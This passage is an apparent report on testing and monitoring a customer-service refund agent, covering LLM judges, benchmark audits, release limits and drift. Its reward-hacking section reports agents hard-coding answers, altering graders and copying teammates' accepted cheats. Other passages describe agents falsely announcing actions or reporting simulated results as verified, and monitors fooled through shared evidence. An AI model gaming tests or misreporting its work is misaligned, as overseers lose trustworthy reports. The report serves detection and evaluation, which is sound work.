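share of alarms that are right = s × d / [s × d + (1 − s) × f]

The table applies this to 100 real versions. Running 200 cases costs $100 per version, and having a person read 20 runs after each alarm costs $200.

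| | 20% of versions faulty | 5% of versions faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty versions flagged | 16 | 4 |
| Sound versions flagged | 8 | 9.5 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 67% | 30% |
| Total cost | $14,800 | $12,700 |
| Cost per fault found | $925 | $3,175 |

The same tool costs more than three times as much per fault when faults are rare, and most of its alarms are false.

Both rates are estimates. With 80 detections out of 100, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%. The true false alarm rate could be from about 5.5% to 17%, and this uncertainty matters more when few versions are faulty. If 5% are faulty, the share of alarms that are right could be from 19% to 43% because of this uncertainty alone. A retailer with a fairly good agent will therefore learn more from extra sound twins than from extra faulty versions.

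A seeded fault may also be harmless. *Veritas* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately damaged correct solutions to 72 command-line and science tasks. The official tests accepted 90 of the 279 damaged solutions (32%), but 75 of those 90 still met every requirement of the task, in some cases because the damage had removed only a printed message. If all the rejected solutions were faulty, the tests missed 15 of 204 faulty solutions, or about 7%. Before counting a seeded fault, the retailer should confirm that it makes the agent fail in at least one case.

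Seeded faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Engineers seed the faults they can think of, usually one at a time, and they tend to choose faults that show up often. A natural fault might affect one conversation in 1,000, and 200 sandbox runs have only an 18% chance of including one of those conversations. The interval of 71% to 87% accounts for chance but not for this difference.

### What LLM judges miss in damaged runs

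The same method works on single runs. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applied it to a simulated support desk much like the retailer's. A script handles each request correctly. A program then changes one step and replays the run, so the tools' results still match the calls. This produced 300 damaged runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, alongside 100 clean ones.

Two judges used the same model, the fairly small Qwen2.5-14B. One read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The other read every step and had instructions to check each one.

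| Planted fault | Flagged by the reply-only judge | Flagged by the step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the eligibility check, refunded a wrong amount, looked up an invented product, or fetched the order again instead of the policy | 109 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Stopped before acting | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 25 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| None (clean runs) | 33 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

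Overall, the reply-only judge flagged 61% of the faults and the step-checking judge 86%. But the reply-only judge's 109 flags in the first row are not evidence of detection, because those four types of fault leave the reply unchanged. The judge got exactly the same text as for the clean run and gave the same verdict. It flagged 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds but none of the clean runs in several other kinds of case. Because the program had planted many of the faults in refunds, the judge flagged a higher share of faulty runs than of clean runs, even for faults it could not detect.

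To correct for this, Mohammadi compares each damaged run with the clean run it came from. The reply-only judge flagged damaged runs only 16 percentage points more often than their clean originals, while the step-checking judge flagged them 83 points more often. A high detection rate alone doesn't show that a judge can tell damaged runs from clean ones. A smaller model detected 99% of the faults, but it did so by flagging 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one.

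The step-checking judge rarely checked the reply against the evidence. It caught one invented sentence, an apology with a voucher, all eight times, but caught the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent told the customer it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the log, and the judge passed the run with 92% confidence. This is a serious problem for the retailer because so many failures in Advani's study involved such announcements. A separate question about the reply might fix this, but the study did not try one.

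It did compare planted faults with natural ones. The same Qwen model ran the support desk for 60 requests, and a program found faults in 13 of the runs, all early stops. In a repeat test, the step-checking judge flagged 44 of the 50 planted early stops but only six of the 13 natural ones. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution, which never happened in the planted versions. The drop from 88% to 46% suggests that detection rates for planted faults overstate how well natural faults are detected, though 13 runs are a small sample and the same model was both agent and judge.

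Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, planted subtler faults in the work of agents that research a question and write a report. The faults covered reasoning, tool use and the final report. A language model made each damaged copy by altering one step or passage, and two annotators confirmed that each of the 472 pairs of original and copy differed as intended. A judge succeeded if it scored the original strictly higher than the damaged copy.

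The best of 14 judges succeeded in 45.7% of pairs with reasoning faults, 54.5% with tool faults and 47.5% with report faults. A tie counted as a miss, and judges that give whole-number scores often tie, so these figures don't mean that the judges did no better than chance. The study doesn't report false alarm rates. Judging one step or passage at a time helped considerably, raising GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning faults from 37.1% to 55.7%, though some faults, such as drifting off topic, were easier to spot in the whole text.

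Annotators can also make twins without damaging anything. *AgentHorizon* (2026) describes pairs of nearly identical computer tasks. A person carries out both tasks correctly, so the recording of each is a realistic failure at the other. The retailer could pair "refund the headphones" with "exchange the headphones" and show a judge each run with the other task's request.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines nine ways to damage a trajectory, including wrong arguments, missing steps and invented tool calls. One adds redundant steps to see whether a judge prefers the longer run. The paper reports no results for trajectories, only for written answers in four languages with one small judge. That judge preferred the original answer to the damaged one in 83.5% of its decisions in Hindi but 66% in Swahili. In Swahili, its verdict stayed the same in only 48% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.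 The exact figures are unreliable because there were just ten original answers per language. Still, a retailer that serves customers in several languages should test its judge with planted faults in each language.

These results also go out of date quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) found that the best AI checkers' detection rate for errors in policy research papers rose from about 30% to 99% in about eighteen months. Current models may well beat the judges above, though checking research papers is different from checking agent runs. A software update can also change the results. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the program that runs the model, its detection rates for faults that don't change the reply fell from between 34% and 76%, depending on the type of fault, to between 20% and 26%. The retailer should repeat the test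 whenever it changes the judge's model, prompt or software.

### Auditing the tests

An accurate judge still gives the wrong verdict if the answer key is wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*. In nine, the expected actions broke the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a booking that did not qualify. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. A team at Amazon had separately found 24 faulty tasks. The two teams agreed that 20 tasks were faulty and 21 were sound, and disagreed about the other nine.

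Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Bad tests therefore probably explain some of the low airline scores in other studies, such as the Agent-C experiments, which used all 50 tasks. But the corrected figure may be too high, because the audit looked only for tasks that failed runs which should have passed, and didn't check for wrongly passed runs.

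Kirgis and colleagues treated a task as suspicious if almost every agent failed it or if more capable agents failed it relatively often. They also gave two language models the policy, the trajectory and the answer key, and asked them whether the test was at fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25 faulty tasks but also nine of the 25 sound ones.

The retailer's cases are probably better than that, but not perfect. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a manual review of 580 new customer-service tasks found 101 that needed correction, or 17%. If 17% of the retailer's 200 cases were faulty and Sonnet's rates stayed the same, it would flag about 92 cases, of which about 33 would be faulty. A person could check only those 92 for $920, instead of all 200 for $2,000, and would miss about one faulty case.

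Careful review at the start doesn't guarantee a sound test either. Three annotators reviewed each of the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% contained errors. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and 82 of them (59.4%) had serious faults. The most common fault was a test that required details the problem never mentioned, such as the name of a function. OpenAI chose hard problems, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole set, but the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the 500, well above the earlier estimate.

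OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some tests passed incomplete fixes. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, but a review led by AI agents did so in only 4.1%. The human reviewers formed their own view of each task before seeing the automated analysis, and the retailer's reviewers should do the same.

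Leaked solutions are harder to spot because the tests look sound. The SWE-bench problems come from public code, and OpenAI found that every model it examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible, and in one its reasoning drew on published release notes. Solutions can also leak through the test environment. The ranking service Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied fixes from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Epoch AI prevents this by blocking network access and deleting the later history.

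The retailer's cases are private, so the main risk is that its own developers gradually fit the agent to them by adjusting the instructions until it passes the same 200 cases. A separate set that the developers never see would reveal this, because the agent would score lower on it. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every published ranking should come with an audit trail, including checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The retailer could keep the same record for its own scores.

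### Agents that pass without doing the work

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting a weakness in the grading, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples, including agents that wrote the expected answer into their code and agents that altered the grading program to report success. The refund agent has few such opportunities with its three tools. But if the retailer uses coding agents to maintain the payment tool, one of them might make the tool return $60 whenever the order number matches the test case.

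A faulty test can lead agents to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one wrong test. Agents could pass that test only by breaking an explicit rule. An honest agent could either submit correct code and fail, or report the test. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what the agents could see of their teammates' work.

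When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when the same conversation moved on to a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of the others. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the difference almost disappeared.

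Rejecting the cheat only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record also cheated. Vaid's conclusion that rejection offers little protection seems too pessimistic, since 34% is far below 94%. Warnings from honest agents worked better while nobody had accepted the cheat. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second.

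Cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one wrong test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating starts in real teams. Still, they show that testing an agent by itself can miss the problem. The retailer should test its coding agents with any record they share, and remove cheats from that record instead of only marking them as rejected.

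Vaid's wrong test also suggests a way to catch cheating, which is to include a few cases that no honest run can pass. The retailer could set the expected refund for one pair of $60 headphones at $73.19. No reading of the policy leads to that amount, so an agent that pays it must have found the answer key. (The retailer should leave this case out of the success rate.)

### Whether test scores predict failures in use

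Even a tool that catches every seeded fault, with correct answer keys and no cheating, may be a poor guide to how well an agent will work for customers. There is little evidence on this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three software projects to review coding agents' changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the maintainers would have rejected about half of them. This doesn't mean that half would have failed in use, because a maintainer may reject working code for its style.

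For customer-service agents, Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues found that results with simulated customers did not reliably predict results with people, but those people were paid participants. Kirgis and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores on the sound airline tasks, although GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a simulated customer pressed for something the policy forbade. An airline with many insistent customers would therefore get very different results from these two agents despite their similar scores. Only the shopping system described in *PEAR* involved real customers, and its evidence consists of two changes.

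The retailer can collect better evidence about its own agent. Before each release, it should write down the failure rate that the tests predict for each kind of request. After the release, people should grade a random sample of live conversations by the criteria the tests use, without knowing the predictions. Complaints cannot replace the random sample, because customers who got too much money rarely complain.

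An overall comparison won't be very informative. If people check 400 conversations for $4,000 and find four failures, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.5%. Comparing kinds of request is more useful. Suppose the tests predict failures in 6% of requests about late deliveries and 0.5% of those about damaged goods. If people check 200 of each, they should find about twelve failures among the late deliveries and one among the damaged goods. If they find seven and six, the tests are bad at identifying which requests the agent is more likely to fail on.

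This comparison includes only versions that did well in the retailer's tests, because the retailer releases no others. The retailer therefore never learns whether the rejected versions would have failed with customers. Running a rejected version in a shadow deployment would provide some evidence, at least about its first decisions.

Each live failure also tests the sandbox. The retailer can recreate the case in the sandbox and run it ten times for $5. If the agent fails again, the test set probably lacked that kind of case. If the agent succeeds every time, the failure may have been a rare accident, or the sandbox may lack something that caused it, such as the customer's impatience.

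Severe failures are too rare to compare in any of these ways. But the monitor records every attempt to look up a customer who hasn't passed the identity check, in the sandbox and in live use, and nobody has to grade those records. If the monitor blocks ten attempts in 10,000 sandbox runs and a hundred in 10,000 live requests, the sandbox understates the rate of this mistake tenfold. Neither count would include an impostor who passes the check by knowing the right postcode.

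## Releasing an agent and testing it again in use

Suppose the refund agent has completed 300 sandbox runs without a severe failure. By the 3/n bound, its true rate of severe failures could still be as high as 1%. At 10,000 requests a week, that would mean 100 severe failures and a loss of $2 million every week. The retailer can't let the agent serve all its customers on that evidence, but it could let the agent serve a few of them or have a person approve the agent's work.

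### How many requests the evidence allows

When it set its targets, the retailer worked out an acceptable failure rate from its volume. To decide on a release, it can reverse the formula and work out an acceptable volume from its test results:

N = B / (u × C)

Here N is the number of requests the agent may handle per week, B is the weekly loss the retailer accepts, C is the cost of one failure, and u is the upper confidence bound on the failure rate. For severe failures, B is $4,000 and C is $20,000. After 300 clean runs, u is 0.01, so the agent may handle 4,000 / (0.01 × 20,000) = 20 requests a week. It may handle 200 a week after 3,000 clean runs, and all 10,000 after 150,000 clean runs.

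The retailer does the same calculation for ordinary failures and uses the lower of the two results. If the agent passed 196 of 200 runs, its ordinary failure rate could be as high as 5%, which allows 2,000 requests a week. The limit for severe failures is lower, so the retailer uses that one.

The table shows what several restrictions would achieve if the rate of severe failures really were 1%.

| Arrangement | Severe failures per week | Expected loss per week | Cost of review per week |
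|---|---|---|---|
| Agent handles all 10,000 requests alone | 100 | $2,000,000 | None |
| Same, but a person must approve payments above $500 | 100 | $2,000,000 | $10 per payment above $500 |
| A person approves every message and payment, and catches 90% of severe failures | 10 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Agent handles 200 requests with the same approval | 0.2 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Agent handles 20 requests alone | 0.2 | $4,000 | None |

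The cap on payments limits wrong payments, but it doesn't prevent disclosures. If every request led to a $60 refund, and a new version of the agent added a zero to one in every 100, the retailer would overpay by $54,000 a week. Its rule that requests above $500 go to a person wouldn't catch these errors, because the customers asked for only $60. The payment tool should therefore hold any payment above $500 for a person to review, whatever the customer asked for. Reviewing the 100 wrong payments would cost $1,000 a week, and the reviewer would presumably notice the extra zero.

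Human approval allows ten times as many requests, but only if the reviewer catches 90% of severe failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks. If the retailer's reviewers caught only half of the severe failures, the expected loss at 200 requests a week would be $20,000 instead of $4,000.

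The retailer can raise the volume as clean live requests add to the evidence. With its figures, n clean runs allow n/15 requests a week, so each clean week raises the permitted volume by a fifteenth. Starting from 20 requests, the agent would take 97 weeks to reach 10,000. If it started with 30,000 clean sandbox runs, which cost $15,000, it would begin at 2,000 requests a week and take 25 weeks. Both figures assume that the retailer notices every disclosure, that sandbox runs are as informative as live requests, and that nobody changes the agent in the meantime. (Few software teams leave anything alone for 97 weeks.)

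The retailer should write down these limits, and the conditions for reversing a release, before it sees the results. For instance, it could return the agent to shadow deployment after one confirmed disclosure and keep it there until engineers have found the cause.

### The limits of testing, and what other evidence adds

Butler and Finelli described this problem in aviation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They argued that testing can't show that aircraft software meets the standard for catastrophic failures, which is less than one in a billion hours. By the 3/n bound, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without such a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

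Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If all we know about a system is that it has worked for some period without failing, the chance that it will work for another period of the same length is only about even. For the refund agent, if every failure rate was equally plausible before the test, the chance that m more requests follow n clean runs without a severe failure is

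(n + 1) / (n + 1 + m)

After 300 clean runs, the agent would have a 3% chance of getting through its first 10,000 requests.

The retailer also knows that its lookup tool returns nothing about a customer until that customer has passed the identity check. Suppose an engineer who has studied the code is 90% sure that this check covers every route to customer data, and thinks there is a 10% chance of an overlooked route that leaks data in one request in 1,000. An agent with such a leak has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 clean runs. If the agent completes them, the probability that it has such a leak falls from 10% to about 0.55%. The expected rate of severe failures is then 5.5 in a million, or about $1,100 a week, which is well within the retailer's limit of 1 in 50,000. Without the engineer's judgement, the retailer could conclude from the same runs only that the rate is probably below 1 in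 1,000.

The result depends heavily on that judgement. If the engineer had been only 50% sure, the expected rate after the test would be about 47 in a million, more than twice the limit. If the overlooked route involves something the sandbox lacks, such as notes from earlier conversations, the clean runs provide no evidence about it, and the expected rate stays at 1 in 10,000, or one severe failure a week.

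Littlewood and Strigini accepted that prior evidence can help, but doubted that anyone could justify enough confidence for a limit as strict as 1 in a billion. Their doubt is less of a concern at 1 in 50,000, where a careful review of a few tools and a few thousand runs can meaningfully increase confidence.

A small first release also makes a wrong judgement less expensive. If the agent leaks data in one request in 1,000, the expected loss is $4,000 in a first week with 200 requests, compared with $200,000 at full volume.

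### Checks that miss the same failures

Having several checks might also reassure the retailer. A program searches messages for other customers' data, an LLM judge reads them, and a person sees whatever either one flags. If the program and the judge each miss 10% of disclosures, the share that gets past both is 1% only if their misses are independent.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the correct formula. If M₁ and M₂ are the events that the first and second checks miss a failure, then

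P(both miss) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁)

The last term is the second check's miss rate on the failures that the first one missed. Suppose the program misses ten of 100 disclosures, and the judge misses six of those ten. Then 6% of disclosures get past both, six times as many as the simple multiplication suggests. The paper argues that checks which read the same inputs will often have this problem, though it doesn't measure this. For example, an impostor who knows the right postcode gets a valid identity record, and every later check that relies on the record will approve the disclosure.

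An experiment by McDonnell and colleagues, cited in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), also measured such overlaps, using three agents that sorted cases together. The agents' joint error rate was 3.53 times what it would have been if they had erred independently, and 57% of the errors occurred when they agreed.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a test of seven defences against attempts to make a model break its rules. In all fifteen pairs that the researchers could compare, both defences tended to miss the same attacks. Almost all of this overlap disappeared when they compared attacks of similar difficulty, so the defences seem to have shared a weakness against hard attacks in general. This weakness still matters to a retailer, because a determined impostor will look for hard attacks.

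Using a different model for the second check may not be enough. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that a system which receives only the checkers' reports can't distinguish independent confirmation from repeated reports of a single source. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study by Zanolini of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way to fool the monitors used evidence that they shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the monitors' votes blocked 7.4% to be equally safe. If all of the retailer's 10,000 weekly requests led to correct payments, the first rule would block 90 payments a week and the second would block 740.

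Evidence of an error helps only if an agent acts on it. For the main part of *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a language model annotated 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. The agents acted on that evidence in seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified. The agents responded to a suspected problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response completely removed the error.

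The researchers mention checking only 11 of these annotations by hand. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often such checks succeed. But the sample supports giving each additional check evidence that the agent and the earlier checks did not use, such as the result of a call to the customer's registered phone number.

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it an open question whether the safeguards around agents fail independently enough to be relied on together. The retailer can measure the overlap between its own checks by running them on the same seeded faults. It needs many faults, because only those that the first check misses are informative. If the judge misses six of the ten faults that the first check missed, its true miss rate on such faults could be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

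### How companies decide

An August 2026 survey by the news site VentureBeat suggests that companies have become more reluctant to release changes on automated results alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of respondents at firms with autonomous agents allow some changes to go live without human review or plan to within a year, down from 75% in July. That 56% includes 32% who already allow it for specific low-risk agents or changes and 24% who are working towards it. Another 42% expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

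Their caution has some basis, since 61% of respondents whose firms test before release said that an agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers within the past year. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), an earlier survey of 157 firms, found that half had released an agent that passed its tests and then failed a customer. The two surveys may have counted different groups of firms, so the difference doesn't show that such failures became more common.

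The 61% also doesn't show how good the tests were. A firm with one failure in a hundred releases counts the same as a firm with a failure every week, and the figure leaves out the failures that the tests prevented.

In the August survey, 30% of respondents expected human review to grow more than any other kind of spending on reliability over the next year. Another 26% chose tools for observing agents in use, 21% automated evaluation, and 11% safety and policy evaluation, while 11% expected no increase. The gap between the first two is too small to be statistically meaningful, and the answers don't show how much anyone spends.

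These figures come from 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the July respondents were a separate group. More of the August respondents had the final say over AI purchases (53%, compared with 44%), but this doesn't explain the fall, because the share also dropped among respondents with the final say, from 88% to 61%. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that these respondents were more cautious than July's, but weak evidence about companies in general.

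The retailer can also base its checks on the risk of each change. Automated tests may be enough for a new greeting, but a person should review a change to the lookup tool before it is released.

### One agent followed for five months

An agent that passes a release test may not be reliable a month later. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, followed an agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. The agent conducted roughly 32,000 to 91,000 interviews a week. From March to August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, using a nine-part checklist that included delays and conversation structure.

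One reviewer scored everything from the start, and a second joined in May. On the same batches, the second reviewer's overall scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower (one standard deviation is roughly the typical spread of scores between interviews). The two mostly agreed on whether something had happened, such as a video freezing, but disagreed on matters of degree, such as how long a pause was too long. Despite giving lower scores, the second reviewer flagged fewer critical failures.

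Because the stricter reviewer joined while the agent was improving, the raw average hardly changed. Zhang and Esposito estimated the difference in strictness from the batches that both reviewers had scored. After correcting for it, they found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. The first reviewer's scores alone also rose clearly, which supports the correction. These results don't rule out that both reviewers became more lenient over time, or that a change in the applicants made the interviews easier.

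The same thing could easily happen to the retailer. Suppose one reviewer fails 4% of conversations and a new one would fail 8% of the same conversations. If they split the work equally, the measured failure rate rises from 4% to 6% although the agent hasn't changed. That would look like 200 extra mistakes a week, at a cost of $8,000. Two reviewers should therefore score the same part of every batch independently.

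The overall score also hid the worst failures. It improved after a large update in April, even though the estimated rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in May. That rate then fell to 2.5% in August. A fault in the recording system may have caused some of the apparent failures.

In a test version of the agent, by contrast, the reviewers' general impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 while the checklist scores barely changed. The firm never released that version unchanged. The retailer should keep a general question on its own form, in case its checklist also leaves something out.

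Much of the change in the agent's results had no recorded cause. The largest jump came in late May, seven weeks after the last logged release. Someone may have changed a setting without recording it, the supplier may have updated the model without changing its name, or the applicants may have differed from earlier ones. A firm that tests only after its own releases would have missed the jump.

Zhang and Esposito used this movement to estimate how long a test result stays useful. Between releases, the variance of the agent's true score grew by about 0.0074 a week. The largest change they saw around a release was 0.20 standard deviations, which is a variance of 0.04. Right after the last batch, the uncertainty in their estimate was already about 0.003. The time until a change of that size could go unnoticed is therefore

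(0.04 − 0.003) / 0.0074 ≈ 5 weeks

With only 14 batches, the 95% interval runs from 1 to 21 weeks. The estimate also depends mostly on the jump in late May. Without that jump, the data show no clear drift. Five weeks is therefore a rough guide for this agent, and the retailer should not adopt it as a standard.

Support tickets give some independent evidence that the agent improved. The number of tickets about interviews stayed roughly flat while the number of interviews almost doubled, and it fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems. But every part of the service was under evaluation, so there was no comparison group to show whether the evaluation caused the improvement. The reviewers produced findings every two weeks, but the firm updated the live agent only three times.

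The reviewers' pay averaged $7,806 a month. In September, the firm received 428 fewer interview tickets than it would have if their ratio to technical tickets had stayed at its May level. If a ticket costs $100 to handle, the programme pays for itself if it caused at least 18% of that reduction. If a ticket costs $25, it must have caused at least 73%. The true cost of a ticket is unknown, and both estimates exclude the engineers' time.

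### How often to test again

Testing too often wastes money on tests, while testing too rarely leaves the retailer making decisions on old results. Zhang and Esposito derive the interval that balances these costs. Let h be the number of weeks between batches and c the cost of a batch, so testing costs c/h a week. Let q be the drift, meaning the variance that builds up each week, and k the weekly loss per unit of variance. The added variance grows from zero just after a batch to qh just before the next one, so it averages qh/2 and costs kqh/2 a week. The total to minimise is

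c/h + kqh/2

Setting the derivative with respect to h to zero gives c/h² = kq/2, and therefore

h = √(2c / (kq))

The retailer pays $2,000 to have people check a batch of 200 live conversations. If k is $50,000 and q is 0.02, then h = √(4,000 / 1,000) = 2 weeks. Testing and drift then cost $1,000 a week each. Testing every week or every four weeks would raise the total from $2,000 to $2,500 a week.

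The square root makes the answer less sensitive to errors in q, which is useful because q is hard to estimate. With the drift that Zhang and Esposito measured and the retailer's other figures, the time between tests would be 3.3 weeks. Across their 95% interval for the drift, that time ranges from 1.6 to 6.9 weeks.

The formula holds when the sampling error of a batch is small compared with the drift between batches, though it isn't very sensitive to this condition. If the variance from sampling were 0.04, as large as the drift over two weeks, the full version of the formula would give 1.7 weeks instead of 2.

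Other conditions matter more. The loss must grow with the square of the error in the retailer's estimate, and k must stay constant, which it won't if the number of requests doubles. The retailer must also be able to fix the problems it finds, because otherwise testing has no value. Finally, the drift must build up steadily and at random. If the agent changes in sudden jumps, as the interviewing agent did, a fixed schedule works poorly. The retailer should then also test after any event that could cause a jump, such as its own updates, a notice from the model's supplier or the start of the Christmas season.

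Automated tests can run more often because they cost less. For a batch of 200 sandbox runs at $100, the same k and q give an interval of about three days. But the sandbox can't detect changes in what customers ask for, so it would reveal only part of the drift, and the best interval would be somewhat longer.

Neither kind of batch will reliably catch a rise in severe failures, since 200 runs or conversations are too few. The retailer should also watch how many lookups the monitor blocks, a count that covers every request. If the count jumps, the retailer should reduce the agent's volume and investigate the same day.

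## Deciding how much to spend

The retailer knows what its tests cost: $100 for 200 sandbox runs, $2,000 for a person to review 200 conversations, and $15,000 for the 30,000 runs needed to bound a rare failure. To set a budget, it also has to work out what the results are worth. The usual measure is the *value of information*, the expected gain from deciding after seeing a test result instead of before. The value is zero if the retailer would make the same decision whatever the result.

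### One release decision

Suppose a new version of the refund agent would earn the retailer $50,000 if it is sound and lose $150,000 if it is faulty. The retailer can release it or keep the old version, which earns nothing extra. If the chance of a fault is 20%, releasing without a test is worth on average

0.8 × $50,000 − 0.2 × $150,000 = $10,000

The available test has the same error rates as the tool in the seeded-fault example, so it flags 80% of faulty versions and 10% of sound ones. If the retailer releases only when there is no alarm, its expected gain is

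0.8 × 0.9 × $50,000 − 0.2 × 0.2 × $150,000 = $30,000

The test is therefore worth $20,000, before subtracting what it costs. The table repeats the calculation for other chances of a fault.

| Chance of a fault | Expected gain without the test | Expected gain with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $46,000 | $46,000 | $0 |
| 5% | $40,000 | $41,250 | $1,250 |
| 20% | $10,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
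| 25% | $0 | $26,250 | $26,250 |
| 50% | $0 | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| 70% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The value peaks at a 25% chance of a fault because releasing and holding back are equally good there, so any evidence would decide between them. If V is the gain from a sound version and L the loss from a faulty one, a release is worthwhile only when the chance that the version is sound is at least L / (V + L), which is 75% with these figures. At a 50% chance of a fault, the retailer is less sure whether the version is sound, but the decision is easier because it would hold the version back unless the test gave it a good reason to release.

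At the ends of the table, no test result can change the decision. An alarm raises a 4% chance of a fault to exactly 25%, so if the chance starts below 4%, the retailer should release the version even after an alarm. A clean result lowers a 60% chance to exactly 25%, so if the chance starts above 60%, the retailer should hold the version back even after a clean result.

The retailer can use the same arithmetic to decide which improvement to the test is worth paying for. At a 20% chance of a fault, raising the detection rate to 95% adds 0.2 × 0.15 × $150,000, or $4,500. Halving the false alarm rate adds 0.8 × 0.05 × $50,000, or $2,000. Below a 10% chance of a fault, the order reverses because sound versions then far outnumber faulty ones. At 5%, better detection adds $1,125 and fewer false alarms add $2,375.

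A perfect test would be worth $30,000 at a 20% chance of a fault, because at most it would prevent a $150,000 loss one time in five. The retailer can calculate this upper limit before anyone designs a test. A real test may be worth much less if natural faults are harder to find than seeded ones. If the retailer's test detected 46% of faults, the rate Mohammadi's step-checking judge achieved on natural early stops, it would be worth $9,800 instead of $20,000 at a 20% chance of a fault, and nothing at 5%.

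### Findings that nobody can act on

After a release, the main decision is what to repair. Zhang and Esposito prove that evaluating an agent has no value if the findings can't change the repairs, either because nobody is available to make them or because managers have fixed the schedule in advance. Evaluation reduces losses only through repairs, so if the repairs stay the same, the losses do too, and the firm has only added the cost of the evaluation. A test before a release is equally useless if managers will keep to a promised launch date whatever the result.

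Adding engineers doesn't steadily raise the value of a test. In Zhang and Esposito's example, exactly one of two suspected faults is real. To put this in dollars, suppose the real fault costs $10,000, each repair costs $1,000, and a perfect test can identify which fault is real.

| Repairs the engineers can make | Expected gain without the test | Expected gain with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
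| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| One | $4,000 | $9,000 | $5,000 |
| Two | $8,000 | $9,000 | $1,000 |

If the engineers have time for only one repair, they need the test result to choose the right one. If they have time for two, they can make both, and the test saves only the $1,000 they would waste on the wrong one. The retailer therefore can't set its testing budget without knowing its repair budget. It should probably pay for more repairs if known faults are waiting to be fixed, and for finding more faults if its engineers are idle.

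The recruitment firm made few updates despite a steady flow of findings. Zhang and Esposito take this as a sign that repairs were scarcer than information, though the pattern would look the same if the firm had saved up changes for a few large releases. The firm cited no findings in its change log, which is partly why they couldn't estimate how much the evaluation had helped. They recommend recording which finding prompted each change and deliberately varying how intensively the firm evaluates the agent over time. Evaluating the agent for only some groups of users would not provide a comparison, because they all share the same agent and any repair reaches everyone.

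### Checking before a single action

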